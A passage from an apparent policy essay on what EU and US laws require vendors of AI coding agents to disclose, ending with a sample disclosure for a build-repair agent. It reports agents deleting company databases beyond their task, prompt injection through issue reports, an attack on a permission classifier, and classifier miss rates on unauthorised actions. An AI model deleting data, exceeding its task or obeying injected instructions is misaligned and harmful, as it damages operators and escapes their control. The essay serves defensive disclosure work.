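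Microsoft warns designers that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users. Vendors could test their security documentation the same way, for example by asking ten customers to set up an unattended agent with the documentation open and then checking where the credentials ended up.

Vendors that disclose limits may also lose customers to those that don't. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges reduced participants' desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Participants' belief that the system was trustworthy barely changed, so they may have just found it less useful. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce the desire to use it. Preparing people for the email assistant's mistakes increased acceptance, which suggests that stating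 limits once, in advance, deters fewer customers than expressing doubt in every other answer.

Developers might also reward some kinds of candour. Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, developers wanted agents that stay within bounds, show what they are doing or let people undo it. A vendor can't credibly offer bounds without stating what they are. But these are survey answers, and none of the studies tracks what companies buy. If competitors can look safer by not mentioning the same risk, a vendor has a commercial reason to stay silent even when disclosure would help its customers.

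## What the law requires operators to be told, applied to one agent

A law that made every vendor disclose its agent's limits could remove the commercial advantage of staying silent. European law comes closest to this. The EU's AI Act requires vendors to disclose test results and known limitations, but only for high-risk systems, which most coding agents aren't. The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary software but doesn't require test results. Even when both laws apply in full, a vendor could sell the build-repair agent without telling its operator how often the permission classifier fails.

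The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Main duty | Applies from | Build-repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions with limits, test results and oversight measures | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Normally outside |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Reports to authorities and notice to affected users | 11 September 2026 | Covered if it runs on software sold in the EU |
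| Cyber Resilience Act, user information | Security instructions for users | 11 December 2027 | Same |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for private individuals | 9 December 2026, for new products | Covered, but not for the operator's business losses |
| California's SB 53 | Reports to the state | January 2026 | Only in extreme cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports to the state | 1 January 2027 | Only in serious cases |

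### Article 13 of the AI Act

The AI Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". Providers of high-risk systems have to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The European Commission's *Article 13*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, lists what the instructions must contain:

- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
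- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, with the metrics used and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change them
- circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- where relevant, help with interpreting the output, performance for particular groups of people, and details of the input or training data
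- changes to the system that the provider planned at the time of its first official assessment
- measures for human oversight
- the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

The third item would help an operator most. For a permission classifier, the miss rate is an obvious metric. The provider would also have to describe circumstances that raise it, such as shared systems where other people's jobs have similar names. Instructions that gave only the provider's best result would be hard to call complete.

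The fourth item may not cover purely financial harm. If an agent deletes a company's order records, the company loses money, but nobody's health or fundamental rights are necessarily at risk. A provider might therefore leave that danger out of its list of risks, although it could still be relevant to robustness.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it's for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups. The first is stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, to which the National Law Review adds credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is systems built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Repairing software isn't in either group, so a few examples may help:

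- An agent that repairs a bank's failed builds is normally outside Article 13.
- If the agent writes code for the bank's credit-scoring system, the scoring system needs the instructions, but the agent doesn't.
- If an employer uses the agent's records to score its programmers and decide on promotions, that use probably falls under employment.
- An agent that acts as a safety component in running an electricity network probably falls under critical infrastructure.

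In the last two cases, the operator may have created the high-risk use itself. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The operator would then have to write the instructions, and it would need test results that perhaps only the vendor has.

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date for systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. *Article 13* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates.

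### The Cyber Resilience Act: instructions for users

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is more likely to cover the build-repair agent, because it applies to software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU. Claude Code and Codex CLI, which developers download and run, seem to fit that description.

The model behind these tools runs on the vendor's servers. The Act covers a remote service like this if the vendor developed it, or had it developed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Anthropic's model service for Claude Code seems to meet that test. A code editor that sends its requests to another company's model is a harder case, because the Act excludes cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A purely hosted agent, such as Codex cloud opened in a browser, may fall outside the Act altogether.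 A separate EU directive covers the security of cloud providers, but it doesn't require them to give users the same instructions.

From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer has to tell users, among other things:

- the product's intended purpose, the security environment the manufacturer provides and the product's security properties
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks
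- what users must do, at first setup and afterwards, to use the product securely
- how changes to the product can affect the security of data
- where to report vulnerabilities, and when security support ends

The second item would probably cover most of the design limits in Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation, such as leaks through approved domains. Unlike Article 13's list of risks, it includes dangers to a company's data. But none of the items covers how often a control fails.

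The manufacturer has to keep online instructions available for at least ten years, or for the support period if that is longer. Anthropic rewrote its sandboxing page between May and October 2026, and an operator who wants to know what Anthropic promised on the old page has to find a saved copy. A ten-year archive would make such changes easier to check if vendors kept every version.

The Act also affects default settings and unannounced security fixes. Products must have a secure default configuration if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies, and a manufacturer that considers a requirement inapplicable must justify this in its technical file. Anthropic might therefore have to explain why Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, though the file goes to the authorities and not to operators. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a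 description of the vulnerability, its severity and the affected versions. It can delay this in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the update. This would address Guan's complaint that Anthropic had fixed sandbox bypasses without an advisory.

Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Coding agents change so often that they may not stay exempt for long, but a small update isn't necessarily a substantial modification.

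### The Cyber Resilience Act: reports about attacks

The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and also apply to older products. A manufacturer has to report two kinds of event: a vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting, and a severe incident affecting the product's security. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

1. Within 24 hours of learning about the event, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
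2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification, including any measures that users can take.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

The manufacturer also has to inform affected users, and all users where appropriate. This is the only duty here that already requires a vendor to inform operators. It has no deadline in hours, but the authorities can warn users themselves if the manufacturer is too slow. Small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

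The release of an altered version of Cline's program in February 2026 would probably count as a severe incident if it happened now. An unauthorised party got code of its choosing onto users' machines, and the Act includes incidents that are merely capable of introducing malicious code.

By contrast, Rehberger's attack on auto mode doesn't count as active exploitation, because it was a researcher's demonstration and the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. If a criminal used the same method, Anthropic could still argue that auto mode had worked as designed. That argument looks weak, because the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a vendor's "best effort" label doesn't change whether someone can exploit the flaw.

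The Act's application is least certain for accidents with no attacker. At PocketOS, an agent deleted data with a valid token. The Act's test is whether the event affected the product's ability to protect important data, which is hard to apply when the product itself deleted the data. Under the Act, Cursor might have to warn its users if an attacker hijacked an agent, but not if the agent exceeded its task without an attacker's involvement.

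### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets out who must pay when a defective product causes harm. It treats software as a product, whether or not the user paid for it, but excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The first official text of the directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this to after 8 December, so the first day covered is 9 December. Because the directive works through national laws, a claimant will have to rely on the law of a particular country.

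The Directive offers little to a company that runs the build-repair agent. Only natural persons can claim, and the Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It would not have covered the losses at PocketOS and SaaStr. Someone who uses a coding agent for a hobby and loses family photographs could have a claim.

The operator could also be the defendant. If it sells software and its agent releases a faulty update that destroys customers' private files, the operator is the manufacturer of the updated software, and the customers can claim compensation from it.

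Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its presentation and instructions, along with its foreseeable use. A vendor's liability may fall if the injured person was also at fault, for instance by ignoring a clear instruction. But the vendor can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and according to the Directive's introductory text, listing every conceivable side effect doesn't make a defective product safe. Liability also doesn't fall because a third party contributed to the damage, so a vendor whose defective agent followed a hidden instruction couldn't pay a victim less by blaming whoever wrote it.

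One legal defence could discourage vendors from disclosing limitations. A vendor escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, and a vendor that has published the limitation can hardly claim this. But staying silent offers little protection, because the test is whether the defect was discoverable, regardless of what the vendor admitted. A court can also order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence once a claim looks plausible. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the vendor can rebut this.

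### Reports to California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires reports to the state within 72 hours.

These laws are about catastrophes. The incidents SB 53 covers include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from events such as one that kills more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. A deleted customer database wouldn't qualify. The reporting duty falls on companies that train frontier models, so a company that only builds a harness around someone else's model doesn't have to report anything.

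Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to the state, not to operators. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and provides for an anonymised annual summary. A regulator might use a report to demand changes that make operators safer, but operators running the same agent in the meantime would still need a separate warning, which European law requires and these reporting duties don't.

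### What official guidance adds

Guidance from government agencies now covers accidents better than these laws do. Anthropic had told NIST that existing definitions of a security incident leave accidents out. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October, introduces a broader category. It covers significant actions by an agent that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026, so the document calls this an "SI control incident".)

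The deletion of Lemkin's database during a freeze would probably fit this definition, but a prompt injection would not, because the definition excludes actions directed by an adversary. The document recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly after an incident. Its ten practices are all voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them.

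The joint guidance that CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, has more for an ordinary operator. Several of its recommendations apply directly to the build-repair agent:

- In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and pass the decision to a person.
- Designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent should have no say in this.
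- The agent should run somewhere without write access to the logs.
- An operator should start with little access and extend it only as evaluations justify this.

The guidance also warns that many agent evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A miss rate is therefore of little use without a description of the test that produced it.

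More detailed American guidance is still to come. Respondents to a NIST request for information widely agreed that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents, and they wanted government guidance on implementation (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). NIST plans to include a set of security controls for organisations that use a single agent in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. By 20 October 2026, however, it had posted only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which is a different kind of system. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the harm, with comments open until 18 December. The draft could at least give vendors a common vocabulary for describing what a control covers.

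### A sample disclosure for the build-repair agent

Suppose a supplier sells the build-repair agent as a ready-made product based on Claude Code. The agent runs unattended on a Linux build server, with the sandbox and auto mode on. The sample below uses published test results and Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, and it addresses the operator as "you".

The Cyber Resilience Act's list of user information seems to require the entries marked "Law" from 11 December 2027. None of the laws discussed here requires them yet. The other entries are good practice, although Article 13 of the AI Act would also require the test results if the agent were high-risk.

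> **Build-repair agent, sample version 1.0, 5 December 2026**
>
> This agent repairs failed builds in one repository. It is not for releasing software or changing live systems. Anyone who can file an issue report may be able to redirect it. Before the first run, keep your deployment token off the build server, run the whole agent in a virtual machine, and make sure only a person can merge its changes.

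| Entry | Status | Sandbox for shell commands | Network filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it enforces | Law | Commands and the programs they start can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and folders you add | Sandboxed commands can connect only through a proxy, which checks hostnames against your approved domains |
| What it doesn't cover | Law | Reading most files on the machine; file tools, hooks and connected servers; damage inside the project; flaws in the kernel | Data sent through approved domains; disguised destinations; web tools, hooks and connected servers |
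| Miss rate and test | Good practice | No published rate | No published rate for a domain list. With network isolation on, attack effects fell from 100% to zero in one simulated repair task, using a different model (HarnessSecurity-Bench, October 2026) |
| Default | Good practice | Off | No approved domains once the sandbox is on |
| If it fails | Law | If the sandbox can't start, commands run without file or network limits | Anything the agent can read may leave the company for good |
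| What you must do | Law | Turn it on. Set `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false | Approve only GitHub and one package registry, lock the list, and don't use `bypassPermissions` |
| Version and date | Law for the version | Claude Code, as documented in October 2026 | Same |

| Entry | Status | Withheld deployment token | Permission classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it enforces | Law | Claude Code removes the variable you name before each sandboxed command | A second model reviews most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services. This is a best-effort control |
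| What it doesn't cover | Law | Copies of the token elsewhere; hooks and connected servers; commands outside the sandbox | Edits inside the project; pushes to the main branch, which it allows; facts that appear only in command output; attacks made up of harmless-looking steps |
| Miss rate and test | Good practice | No published rate | 17% of 52 real overeager actions (March 2026); 11% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (August 2026); 81% of 142 unauthorised actions after vague maintenance requests (spring 2026). None of these tests covered build repair |
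| Default | Good practice | Off | Off for unattended runs |
| If it fails | Law | Anyone with the token can release software to your live servers | The action runs with all the access the agent has |
| What you must do | Law | Release software from a separate job. Revoke the token if it ever appears in a log | Write rules that deny release commands, and keep a way to stop the agent from outside |
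| Version and date | Law for the version | Setting added in June 2026 | The 17% is for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The current default is Sonnet 5, with no published score on those 52 actions |

A vendor that supplied only the entries marked "Law" would tell the operator that the classifier has gaps, but not how often it failed in tests or that nobody has tested it on build repair.

The legal marks follow a plain reading of the Act, and authorities may read it differently. They could decide, for example, that an instruction to turn the sandbox on makes no sense unless the supplier also states that it's off by default, which would make disclosing the default a legal requirement too. The Act also requires a real disclosure to include the supplier's address, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and the date when security support ends.

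The operator has to add its own credentials, approved domains and connected services to the disclosure, as with an agent card. The supplier should update its part whenever a new release changes a control. If the disclosure were machine-readable, the operator's build system could block the agent from starting when the installed software no longer matches it. The Cyber Resilience Act already encourages machine-readable warnings about exploited vulnerabilities.

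### Whether a long disclosure protects the vendor instead

Critics argue that long disclosures mainly protect the vendor. Perhaps few people read them, and after an accident the vendor can point to the paragraph that mentioned the danger. Article 13 requires instructions to be both concise and complete, but a vendor worried about lawsuits will probably favour completeness over concision.

The objection is weaker for consumers in Europe, because a long list of warnings can't cancel a vendor's liability under the Product Liability Directive. It is stronger for the businesses that run most build-repair agents. They have no claim under the Directive for lost business data and depend largely on their contracts and national law, under which a vendor can argue that the operator knew about a risk and accepted it. The more risks the vendor has listed, the easier this argument becomes, even if nobody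 at the operator's company read the whole list.

Shortening disclosures by omitting limits would be worse for operators, because the vendor would still know about the limits and operators wouldn't. The content of a disclosure is a better guide than its length to whom it serves. "The agent may make mistakes" protects the vendor after almost any accident, whereas telling operators to set `failIfUnavailable` to true exposes the vendor to the question of why that isn't the default.

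The sample starts with three actions that would prevent much of the harm even if the operator read no further. The tables that follow are for the person who configures the server or approves the purchase.

The best way to shorten a disclosure is to change the product. If the agent would not start without its sandbox, the supplier could delete that warning and its instruction. If the token never reached the build server, the supplier could also delete most of a column. Each instruction a vendor adds points to a default it should reconsider, and a regulator could ask why the operator has to make the change by hand.
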